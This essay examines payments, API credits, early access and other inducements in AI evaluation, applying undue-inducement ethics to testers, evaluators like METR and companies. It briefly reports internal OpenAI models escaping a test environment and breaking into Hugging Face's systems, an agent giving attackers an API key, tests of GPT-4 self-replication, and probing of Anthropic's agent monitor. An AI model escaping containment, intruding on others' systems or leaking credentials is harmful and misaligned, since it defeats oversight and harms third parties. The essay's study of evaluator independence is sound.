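# Payments, early access and other inducements in AI evaluation and pre-deployment testing

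## Who takes part in AI testing and what they are offered

AI evaluation is the testing of an AI model to find out what it can do, how it behaves and what harm it might cause. Testing done before a model is released is called pre-deployment testing. The developers of the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run many tests themselves but also bring in outsiders, often before release. The outsiders usually get something in return, such as a fee, free use of the model, early access to unreleased technology or sometimes a promise that the company will not sue them. An inducement is anything of value offered to a person or organisation for taking part in a test or study. The term does not imply wrongdoing, and few people could afford to test AI models for nothing. But an inducement may influence who agrees to test and what they report, and people outside the companies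 have few ways other than these reports to judge whether an unreleased model is safe.

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, summarised a fairly typical test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (METR, 2026). Its staff ran the model on 38 of their hardest software tasks through an API, which lets a customer's software use a model over the internet. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, and the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend and probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic, so it relied on the company for both the model and some of the information it needed to interpret the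 results.

Most outside testers still need the company's consent for this kind of access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the companies' safety policies, in which OpenAI says it will work with third parties "when available and feasible", and Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they will do so "as appropriate". Some newer rules require outside review. Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models. An Illinois bill, SB 315, requires large developers to have their compliance audited every year by a third party, which the developer itself retains. The US federal government has kept its arrangements voluntary. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had gone through a model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft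 and others but would not publish it. Under the executive order behind it, the framework is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a company can presumably decline.

### Four kinds of participant

Individuals are the most varied group. Some are study subjects. A researcher might ask people without scientific training to plan a laboratory procedure, giving half of them access to a model to measure how much it helps. Others are experts, such as virologists or security specialists, whom a company asks to probe a model within their own field. Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave, for instance by getting around its safeguards. Much of what these people receive is ordinary pay for their work, although a named credit or the prospect of a job may well matter more than the fee to a young researcher.

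Evaluators are organisations outside the AI company that test its models or review its safety practices. They include METR, SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and, more recently, the consulting firm Accenture. An evaluator without access to the newest models has little to publish, so access is arguably worth more to many of them than money. Testing also involves large bills for model use, which companies can cover with API credits (free or discounted use of their models). Evaluators have different policies on accepting fees and credits.

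Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, are publicly funded, so fees have little influence on them. They still need access as much as other testers do, and so far they have mostly obtained it by agreement. In May 2026 the US government announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it assess new models before release. *US to assess new AI models before their release* (The Star, 2026) reports that officials described these agreements as renegotiated versions of ones from Joe Biden's presidency.

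AI companies also need inducements to take part, even though they hold the models and usually the money, because outside assessments have drawbacks for them. Charnock and colleagues list the main ones: evaluators may see valuable trade secrets, they may uncover improprieties that bring legal or reputational trouble, and staff have to set other work aside to help them. An evaluator that wants access therefore has to offer terms the company will accept. It can grant a redaction right, which is a contractual right for the company to remove information from the report before publication. It can also allow a silent exit, which lets the company leave an assessment partway through without the public learning of it.

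What each group may receive differs a good deal:

| Inducement | Individuals | Evaluators | Government institutes | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | Hourly pay, flat payments, bounties | Contract fees, often from the company under test | Seldom; public budgets cover the work | Seldom; the company is usually the payer |
| API credits | Free model use | Free or discounted model use | Free model use for tests | Not applicable |
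| Early or deeper access | Unreleased models | Unreleased models; for some, internal systems and staff | Unreleased models, by agreement | Outside expertise and early warning of flaws |
| Investment | Rare | Money to build capacity, or a stake in the evaluator | Not applicable | Possible indirect benefit, if scrutiny reassures investors |
| Jobs | Work at the company or an evaluator | Openings for staff at the company | Openings for staff at the company | A pool of experienced recruits |
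| Reputation | Named credit in published reports | Standing as a trusted evaluator | Standing as a technically able authority | Public trust |
| Control over publication | Usually little | A right to publish, within agreed limits | Depends on the agreement | Redaction right, silent exit |
| Legal protection | A promise not to sue testers who act in good faith | The same promise, or contract terms | Depends on statute and agreement | Confidentiality terms |

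### Harm to the participant and harm to the public

An inducement can create a conflict of interest, which exists when a secondary interest, such as income or continued access, risks distorting professional judgement. A tester whose next contract depends on the company has a conflict of interest even if their report is entirely accurate.

If a company offers a high fee for spending weeks drawing violent or abusive material out of a model, some people who are short of money may accept work they would otherwise have judged bad for them. Their results may be sound, and any harm falls on the workers themselves. Research ethics has a formal test for such offers, called undue inducement.

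Suppose an evaluator has a comfortable contract and a staff who enjoy working with unreleased models. Nobody there needs protection from the offer. But if the director drops an awkward finding to keep the contract, everyone who relies on the report is worse off, and none of them agreed to the arrangement. A participant's consent does much to settle whether a company has wronged them, but consent does nothing for the public here. The remedies can also differ, since higher pay may be just what an underpaid red-teamer is owed but could make an evaluator more dependent on the company.

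Critics of the evaluators have mostly been concerned about harm to the public, and money is only part of their case. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. The comparison is fair as to conflict of interest, though such ties are not evidence that METR has ever softened a finding.

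### From GPT-4 to embedded evaluators

Outside testing first drew wide attention when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In the model's system card, a public document on its risks and tests, OpenAI reported that it had engaged more than 50 experts to probe the model. It had also given early access to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. The team tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself without human help, and found it ineffective at this, but did not have access to the final version. OpenAI added that taking part in the red-teaming did not mean endorsing its plans. METR has since cautioned that it did its early work under non-disclosure agreements and without the access that a proper evaluation needs.

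In most testing since then, a few outsiders have still examined a version of the model through an API. Such tests reveal little about how the company uses the model internally, but in 2026 some evaluators began to get more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Charnock and colleagues report that in March one METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about.

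A second, more urgent visit followed in the summer, after internal OpenAI models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days to investigate. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and that there was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The two visits produced findings that an API test could hardly have reached, but they were short and few people took part.

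In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to make such visits permanent. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on every leading AI company to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company, and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support. Amodei modelled the proposal on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. SE Gyges objected that the comparison fails on the most important point, because METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". The objection seems right on that point, since a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors.

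Anthropic's first named partner for embedded evaluation was Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, Anthropic said that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. It also acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that independent evaluation had no settled source of funding. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) pointed out that Anthropic will pay the firm that evaluates it, even though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

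On 15 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Equipment and a workspace are minor compared with a shareholding, but an embedded team can work only as long as the company provides them, which is itself a kind of operational dependence.

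Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it did so. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR for much of the reasoning.

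### What the White House Accord asks of outside auditors

The US government publicly backed outside auditing on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump now prefers for AI. The two-page document describes four layers of control: a company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outsider to assess it, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the whole process (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

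As worded in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the clause on outsiders calls for each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, described the task as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The clause is narrower because it covers the company's controls, not the models, and an auditor could truthfully confirm that weak controls were operating as intended. The clause does not define independence or specify who pays the auditor. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and whether the public will see them is left open.

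The signatories are not legally bound to any of this. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. Deadlines followed on 3 December. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, with no deadline for the auditor to finish. "Hire" is plainer than "partner" and makes the company the auditor's client. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, so an auditor may start work a month before there are any standards to check.

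## The undue-inducement rule and people paid to take part in studies

The rule against undue inducement comes from medical research, where people have long been paid to take untested drugs and ethicists have argued about the practice for decades. The rule's usual starting point in the United States is the Belmont Report, a statement of principles for research on people that a national commission completed in 1979. The commission cited several abuses, including the Tuskegee study, in which researchers kept effective treatment from poor Black men to observe the course of untreated syphilis.

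The commission held that consent is valid only if a person gives it voluntarily, free of coercion and undue influence. *Read the Belmont Report*, on the US Department of Health and Human Services website, defines coercion as an overt threat of harm that one person makes to get another to comply. Undue influence occurs through "an offer of an excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper reward ...". A normally acceptable offer may also become undue if the recipient is especially vulnerable.

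A client who withholds a red-teamer's earned wages until she accepts another assignment is coercing her. Offering her double pay for the assignment isn't coercion, however badly she needs the money, because she can decline and be no worse off. The commission was less clear about undue influence. It conceded that nobody can say precisely where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins, and one of its own examples, threatening to withdraw health services that a person is entitled to, looks more like coercion.

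### What the Common Rule requires

The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with human subjects, makes the principle a duty for researchers. Under the current version, reproduced in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), they may seek consent only in circumstances that "minimize the possibility of coercion or undue influence". An institutional review board, which approves studies in advance on ethical grounds, must also find that the risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge. Participants can leave at any time without penalty, and a consent form may not ask them to waive their legal rights. But the regulation defines neither coercion nor undue influence, and it sets no limit on what researchers may pay. Boards must decide the limit themselves, and many have kept payments low as a precaution.

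In 2019 the department's advisers, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), argued that this caution had gone too far. Their advice, which HHS published, divides payments by purpose. Reimbursement covers costs such as travel and meals, compensation is for time and effort, and appreciation is a small gift of thanks. An incentive is anything beyond what fairness requires that researchers offer to get people to join a study or stay in it. The committee thought only incentives raise a real concern about undue influence, because the other kinds do not make a study much more attractive than other ways of spending the time. It made an exception for people with no income, for whom even ordinary compensation can work as an incentive.

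The committee imagined two people considering the same well-paid study. One asks about the risks, understands them and worries about them, but joins because she needs the money. The other is desperate and wants to sign up without hearing about the risks. The committee thought the offer unduly influenced only the second person, although money decided the matter for both. It advised boards to improve the second person's decision before cutting the payment. Staff can go through the whole consent form with applicants, check that they understand it, and make them wait before signing.

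SACHRP also approved of completion bonuses, with conditions. A study that offers a bonus should still cover participants' costs and pay them for their time as they go, so that anyone who leaves early loses only the bonus. If researchers remove someone for safety reasons, that person should still receive it. In an especially risky study, the board may want to cap the bonus as a share of total pay, because participants' freedom to leave is a check on everyone's earlier judgement, including the board's.

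### Emanuel's four elements

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel defined "undue inducement" more precisely. As Largent and Fernandez Lynch present his account in *Paying Research Participants* (2017), an inducement is undue only if four conditions are all met: someone offers the person a good they want, the offer is excessive by some measure, it leads the person to judge badly, and that bad judgement exposes them to a substantial risk of serious harm.

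Suppose a clinic offers $6,000 for a ten-day drug study, when other work of similar length and discomfort pays $1,500. Dana wants the money, and the offer is four times the going rate, so the first two elements are present. She signs without reading the pages about risk, which is poor judgement. Whether the inducement is undue then depends on the risks those pages describe. Assume that Dana, thinking calmly, would want $1 million to accept permanent liver damage. If the drug causes such damage in 1 person in 50, the expected cost to her is $20,000, well above the $4,500 she gains over ordinary work, and the offer has unduly induced her. If the figure is 1 in 100,000, the expected cost is $10. She would have agreed even if she had read the pages carefully, so on Emanuel's test the inducement is not undue.

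By the same arithmetic, even the 1-in-50 risk would be worth taking if the clinic raised its offer to $30,000, so a rich enough sponsor could seemingly make any danger reasonable. Existing HHS guidance rules this out by telling boards not to treat payment as offsetting risk. A board has to decide whether the study would be acceptable if it paid nothing, and only then consider the money.

### How far ethics-board review settles the matter

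In *Ending Concerns about Undue Inducement*, Emanuel (2004) concluded from this order of events that a trial that meets the other ethical requirements "inherently cannot create the possibility of undue inducement", because those requirements already exclude a substantial risk of serious harm. In the example, the board would presumably reject the 1-in-50 study, and Dana's haste could then do her very little harm. Emanuel thought that people who complain about payment are usually objecting to some other feature of a study. *Unduly Induce Us, Please*, a Bioethics Today commentary on his later work with colleagues, says more bluntly that the condition about risk is the only one that matters ethically.

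Emily Largent and Holly Fernandez Lynch accept most of this. Their companion article, *Paying Research Participants: The Outsized Influence of "Undue Influence"* (Largent and Fernandez Lynch, 2017), gives the example of a neighbour who could reasonably agree to clear your snow for nothing. Offering her $1,000 does not make her agreement unreasonable. They also ask why research should be treated differently from firefighting or police work, where people are paid to accept danger and few think the pay invalidates their consent.

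They worry more about pay that is too low. If a fair price for clearing the snow is $50 and you offer $10, the neighbour may accept because $10 is better than nothing, but you have still exploited her. Low pay can also leave a study with too few participants to answer its question, in which case those who enrolled took risks for little benefit. And a small payment may appeal mainly to people who are short of money, so a board that cuts the fee to protect the poor could end up with mostly poor participants. I give this last argument more weight than the analogy with firefighters, because it applies even if research deserves stricter rules than ordinary work.

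The first objection is that boards approve a study for a population and cannot examine every applicant. Largent and Fernandez Lynch imagine a procedure that risks numbness in the hands or feet. The board may reasonably accept that risk for adults in general, but a concert pianist who enrols for the fee could lose their livelihood. A devout Jehovah's Witness might also join a well-paid study that involves a blood transfusion. Both know something about themselves that the board does not, so its approval gives them little protection. Largent and Fernandez Lynch expect such cases to be rare, and add that even the pianist may have weighed the risk and decided that the money was worth it.

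SACHRP disagrees with Emanuel on a more basic point. The desperate applicant in its example is joining a study that a board has approved, so serious harm is unlikely. The committee still considers him unduly influenced because the money stopped him from thinking. On this view, researchers must make sure that participants think through their decision to join, as well as that the study is safe. In the low-risk version of Dana's case, Emanuel would see no undue inducement, but the committee would want someone to sit down with her and go through the form.

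Grant and Sugarman (2004), in *Ethics in Human Subjects Research*, were concerned with offers that tempt people to act against their better judgement, rather than with the size of the payment. They wrote that a researcher who offers $1,000 for filling in a questionnaire is foolish but has done nothing unethical. In their view, an offer is likely to tempt people in this way when the participant depends on the researcher, the risks are particularly high, the research is degrading, or the participant has a strong or principled aversion that only a large sum will overcome. For example, a psychology professor who gives students extra credit for joining an experiment is offering a small reward, but is using authority over grades to obtain something unrelated to teaching. Paying the students would be better, and recruiting another professor's students would be better still.

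Largent and Fernandez Lynch report that the philosopher Joan McGregor rejected Emanuel's definition. She regards undue inducements as "coercive offers", which leave a person better off but take advantage of their lack of any other acceptable choice. Largent and Fernandez Lynch reply that an oncologist does not coerce a woman with breast cancer by offering surgery, even if she is unlikely to live more than a year without it. That seems right about coercion, but it does not answer McGregor's worry about researchers who profit from other people's poverty. The campaign group Public Citizen has a similar concern. In its *Crucial Human Subjects Research Protections Weakened*, health research director Michael Carome objected that looser federal guidance would permit payments high enough to draw poorer people into risks they would otherwise refuse.

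Boards can also misjudge the risk. In January 2016 a French drug trial put six men in hospital, one of them brain-dead, after each had accepted €1,900 for a two-week stay. Press reports focused on the payment, as though it had been a warning sign. Largent and Fernandez Lynch ask what was wrong with the sum, given what people knew when the men enrolled, and it is hard to name anything. A smaller fee would not have made the drug safer. But the case shows that Emanuel's argument depends heavily on a competent board, so it offers no reassurance where no board has reviewed the work.

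### Lying about eligibility

Payment can also do harm by giving people a reason to lie. Largent and Fernandez Lynch distinguish two cases. Ashley endangers herself by hiding a history of cancer to enter a trial of a treatment that could bring the cancer back. Brian joins a weight-loss study without mentioning that he is already in another one. His lie does him no harm and may be sensible from his point of view, but the researchers can no longer tell which programme caused his weight loss.

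Emanuel's test applies to Ashley but not to Brian, because it requires a risk of harm to the person who accepts the offer. Largent and Fernandez Lynch count both cases as undue influence, partly because participants can seldom tell which entry rules exist for their own safety. The harm in Brian's case falls on everybody who later relies on the study, so finding that the study was safe for him does not prevent it.

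Researchers can guard against lying by participants without lowering pay. SACHRP suggested that they check eligibility by objective measures where they can. It also advised paying the completion bonus to people removed for safety reasons, which takes away one motive for hiding side effects. Largent and Fernandez Lynch also suggest registries that show whether a volunteer is enrolled in another study. They accept that researchers may have to limit payment in extreme cases, where lying threatens a study and nobody can verify what participants report.

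### What experiments on payment have found

Researchers can test whether money clouds people's judgement. Most of the early studies asked people about imaginary trials, and their results gave little support to the concern that it does. According to Largent and Fernandez Lynch, Cynthia Cryder and colleagues found in 2010 that higher offers made people more willing to take part but also led them to perceive more risk and spend longer reading about it. People seem to have treated high payment as a sign of danger. In 2004, John Bentley and Paul Thacker found no link between payment and perceived risk, but higher payment made their respondents more willing to conceal activities that the study forbade.

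In a 2021 study, Scott Halpern and colleagues randomised the payments offered for enrolling in two real clinical trials. In a trial on giving up smoking, they offered 654 people $0, $200 or $500, and the share who consented rose with the payment, from 21.8% to 35.9% to 47.1%. In a trial on encouraging patients to walk more, they offered 642 people $0, $100 or $300, and the amount made no clear difference, with 45.4%, 48.1% and 43.0% consenting. To detect undue inducement, the researchers tested whether perceived risk had less influence on people's decisions when the payment was larger. They found no evidence of this in either trial, and larger payments did not draw in poorer people disproportionately.

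These are the best data on the question because people were deciding whether to enter real trials. But both trials were fairly safe, and $500 is not a life-changing sum for most people, so the results are weak evidence of how someone in debt would decide about a dangerous study that pays $10,000.

The economist Sandro Ambuehl found that payment has an effect earlier, when people decide what to read or watch. He offered participants either $3 or $30 to eat whole insects and let them choose between a video on reasons to do so and one on reasons not to. Those offered $30 were more likely to choose the encouraging video. This can be rational, since a person who will probably accept has more use for information on how to go through with it. But people with the most to gain may then hear the least about the drawbacks. Halpern's participants all received the same consent information, which may be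 part of why payment did them no visible harm. This is a reason to have staff go through the whole form with applicants, as SACHRP advises, rather than let applicants inform themselves.

In 2019, Holly Fernandez Lynch and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether people would lie to qualify for a paid survey, offering 2,275 people $5, $10 or $20. Some were told that they could take part only if they had recently had a flu vaccination, others only if they had not, and a comparison group faced no such condition. Comparing the groups' answers let the researchers estimate how many people had lied without identifying who had. Their estimates ranged from 10.5% to 22.8% across the groups, with no clear increase as the payment rose. A substantial share lied even for $5, so cutting the payment from $20 to $5 would not have solved the problem. All the payments were small, though, and larger sums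 might well have a different effect.

### Study subjects in AI research

AI research now includes trials with human subjects. In the best known, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers in 2025 and paid them $150 an hour to work on 246 real tasks from their own projects. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI tools on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

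The payment raises no problem under Emanuel's test, since the developers ran no serious risk. For skilled programmers, $150 an hour is a good wage but not an extraordinary one, so SACHRP would probably class most of it as compensation. Hourly pay gave the developers little reason to hurry, but that was equally true with and without AI.

METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools and cut the rate to $50 an hour. In February 2026 it announced it would change the design because it no longer trusted the sample. Some developers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The missing people and tasks were therefore probably those for which AI helped most. METR estimated that AI made returning developers 18% faster and new recruits 4% faster, with wide margins of error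 that included no effect. It thought the true gain was probably larger.

Payment affected the result of this trial by influencing which developers took part, a problem the undue-inducement rule does not address. Nobody lied, came to harm or was paid too much. It is hard to tell how much of the distortion came from the lower rate and how much from developers' growing attachment to AI, since both changed between the two trials. A higher fee might have persuaded more of the reluctant developers to take part, which would have produced better evidence.

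Trials of AI help with biology are closer to medical research. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks attempting tasks related to building a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, although the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual steps.

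A study of this length needs people to stay, so a completion bonus is an obvious choice, and SACHRP's conditions fit it well. Lying about eligibility would be a more serious problem. Like Brian, a trained biologist who posed as a novice to earn the fee would be quite safe but would ruin the data. So few people complete the sequence that a handful of impostors in either group could change the comparison, and with it the public's view of how dangerous a model is. Checking applicants' education and work history would do more to prevent this than lowering the fee.

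### Testers outside ethics review

Whether an ethics board has to review such work depends on who pays for it and what it studies. According to HHS, the Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, with exemptions for some categories. A privately funded trial can fall outside it, although universities and journals often ask for ethics approval anyway. The regulation defines a human subject as a living individual "about whom" an investigator obtains information. The developers and the biology novices fit that definition because the researchers were measuring what people could do.

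A red-teamer usually does not count as a human subject under the Common Rule, because the company is studying the model and the tester is a worker who produces the information. Testing that serves only to decide whether a product is ready may not count as research either, because the Common Rule defines research as work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A contractor could therefore spend weeks on violent or abusive material without a review board ever considering whether the work was fit to offer. Employment and contract law still apply, but they do not address that question in the same way.

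Emanuel could tell people to stop worrying about payment because somebody had already screened out serious risks, but here there may have been no such screening. The conditions that Grant and Sugarman listed are also common in this work. The material can be degrading, many people have a strong aversion to it, and a freelancer who hopes for another assignment depends on the client. A high fee is not wrong in itself, but a large bonus for finishing gives people a reason to continue after they have begun to suffer from the work. Paying by the hour with no penalty for stopping would be safer.

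Contractors also lack the participant's right to leave. Grant and Sugarman raised this difficulty in reply to scholars who wanted to treat research subjects as wage earners, with overtime and the right to organise. Workers also have duties, and someone who has contracted to finish a job may not be free to abandon it. Companies could, at little cost, give red-teamers a contractual right to leave and, before they sign, a frank description of the material.

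The most public dispute over individual testers was about too little pay. In November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, put a tool online that let anyone use Sora. In an open letter, they complained that hundreds of artists were testing and giving feedback without pay for a company valued at $150 billion, and that they could share only work that OpenAI had approved. They accused the company of using them for publicity. OpenAI shut off access within hours and said participation was voluntary, with no obligation to give feedback or use Sora.

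OpenAI's answer would largely rebut a charge of coercion or undue inducement, since nobody had threatened the artists, the risks were slight, and they could have stopped at any time. It does not address their actual complaint, which was about exploitation in Largent and Fernandez Lynch's sense, where people may freely accept a bargain that benefits them and still receive less than a fair share. Some of the artists presumably valued early access, or they would not have joined. But SACHRP distinguishes a token of appreciation from compensation for time and effort, and by that standard a company that wants weeks of useful testing should expect to pay for it.

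Higher pay would not have solved the separate problem of the approval requirement. An artist who may publish only what the company likes contributes to a flattering picture of the product, whatever the fee. Research ethics rules are little help here because they are designed to protect the person taking part. For the same reason, it is uncertain how far they can govern organisations that test models on the public's behalf.

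## Money, free credits and investment given to evaluation organisations

An organisation that evaluates AI models may get its income from fees, donations, government contracts or investors, and the companies it tests may supply much of its computing for free. These financial ties do not in themselves make a report false. But even if nobody sets out to mislead, they can affect the many testing decisions that have no single right answer, such as how long to keep trying to make a model misbehave, which failures to dismiss as flukes and how strongly to word the conclusion.

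### How a financial tie can affect judgement

Contingent payment is the simplest case. Suppose an AI company pays an evaluator $200,000 for a test and a further $100,000 if the report finds the model safe to release. After two weeks the testers have found nothing alarming, and they could spend a third week looking. They have a financial incentive to stop, because the extra week would cost them money and finding a serious problem would cost them the bonus. Bounties are also contingent payments, but they reward people for finding faults. A bounty hunter may exaggerate trivial problems, though the client can usually check whether a reported fault is real. Checking that a tester has missed nothing is much harder.

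An evaluator paid a flat fee gets no bonus for a favourable report, but may still hope that the client will return. If the fee is $300,000 a year and the evaluator's director believes that a harsh report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%, the harsh report has an expected cost of $90,000 in the next year alone. The director therefore has much the same incentive as if the contract paid extra for good news. This is true even if the company never threatens or intends to punish criticism, as long as the director thinks it might.

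How much an expected loss of $90,000 matters depends on the evaluator's other income. A firm that earns $30 million a year can ignore it. If the evaluator earns $500,000 in total, the client supplies 60% of its income, and losing the contract would probably mean laying off staff. Taking on more clients would help, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models. An evaluator known for harsh reports might lose several of them at once, although it might also attract companies that want the public to believe their results.

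API credits can also make an evaluator dependent on a company, although they look more harmless than money because they cannot be used to pay salaries. Research on advanced models uses a lot of computing. The evaluator would have to pay the list price for it, while a company that gives credits pays only the cost of running its model. An evaluator that plans its research around free use would have to drop some of it if the credits stopped. It may have no other supplier, at least for models the company has not released.

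Equity can create a conflict of interest whether the evaluator's staff own shares in the AI company or the company owns part of the evaluator. Staff who own shares could lose some of their own savings if they publish a damaging report. A company that owns part of the evaluator may have some say in how it is run, and the evaluator's founders may want the company's support in the next funding round. The company's stake can also create a conflict when the evaluator tests another developer, such as the company's main competitor.

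The prospect of a job at the AI company affects individual testers, even if their own organisation refuses all the company's money. A tester who hopes to work there may not want to embarrass the people who would interview them. But they might equally impress the company's safety team by finding a serious flaw, so it is hard to predict which way the bias would go.

### OpenAI's offer and METR's refusal

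The fullest company statement on fees is OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025). OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation in money, API credits or both, and says some decline because of their own views on accepting it. It also says no payment is "ever contingent on the results of a third party assessment".

That commitment rules out the $100,000 bonus in the example above, but assessors can still hope to have their contracts renewed. OpenAI wants "sustained relationships" with its assessors, for the sensible reason that they learn how to test its models well. It did not name the assessors that accept payment or say how much it pays them, and its published sample contract terms make the agreement itself confidential. Outsiders would therefore struggle to work out how much of an assessor's income comes from OpenAI.

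METR says on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading ones. Its funding comes from donations, plus a small amount from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute. METR considers this independent funding "crucial" for pursuing the research it thinks most promising, and part of how it keeps its work accurate.

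METR does, however, use what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies. Tokens are the small units of text by which companies measure and charge for model use. OpenAI's policy counts subsidised model use as compensation, so an assessor that accepts no money from OpenAI can still be compensated under that policy. METR discloses the tokens and lists them separately from its funding.

When METR uses a company's free tokens to test that company's model, the company is supplying the thing under test, and it would be odd to make the tester buy it. METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering. Those are closer to a grant, because METR would otherwise have to buy them or do less work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided tokens, which at least makes METR less dependent on any one of them.

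Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has accepted a more limited arrangement. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither the organisation nor its staff will take payment for a six-week assessment starting in December 2026. OpenAI will cover the computing and provide devices and a temporary workspace. Transluce needs most of these to do the work at OpenAI and gains little else from them. However, the two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, so Transluce will write its first report while hoping for wider access in that assessment.

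### What a theft revealed about free credits

Evaluators seldom publish the value of the credits they receive, but a theft gives some idea of the scale. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers found an application that one of its researchers had accidentally left open to the internet. They asked an AI agent running there for the key to METR's account with a model developer, and the agent gave it to them. Over three weeks they used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the developer, whom METR did not name, had provided free.

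METR was slow to notice partly because it often runs very large experiments, and staff were used to odd error messages when testing unreleased models. It was also not paying for the tokens, so it had no natural limit on spending, and at the time it could not set a limit on keys of this kind. An organisation that bought its tokens would presumably have noticed when the bill came. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, and it believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information.

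The thieves were using about $200,000 of credits a week, or roughly $10 million a year at that rate. This figure doesn't measure METR's own use, but its staff were evidently used to seeing heavy use. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably afford to buy much of what it now gets free. A small evaluator could not, so free credits might determine whether it could carry out a project at all.

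### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems used as a benchmark for comparing AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced it in November 2024. Professional mathematicians had written problems for it, and Epoch kept them unpublished so that AI companies could not train models on the answers. Many people therefore assumed that no AI company had seen the problems.

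In December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. Epoch updated its paper at about the same time to acknowledge OpenAI's support. It published the terms, including what OpenAI had received in return, only after contributors and other researchers had objected.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes an ordinary commission. Epoch had approached several possible funders, and OpenAI paid it to produce 300 problems. OpenAI owned the problems and could see them and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still completing. Epoch could test any company's models on the benchmark and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else and permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. Epoch asked for permission to disclose it before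 the November announcement and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

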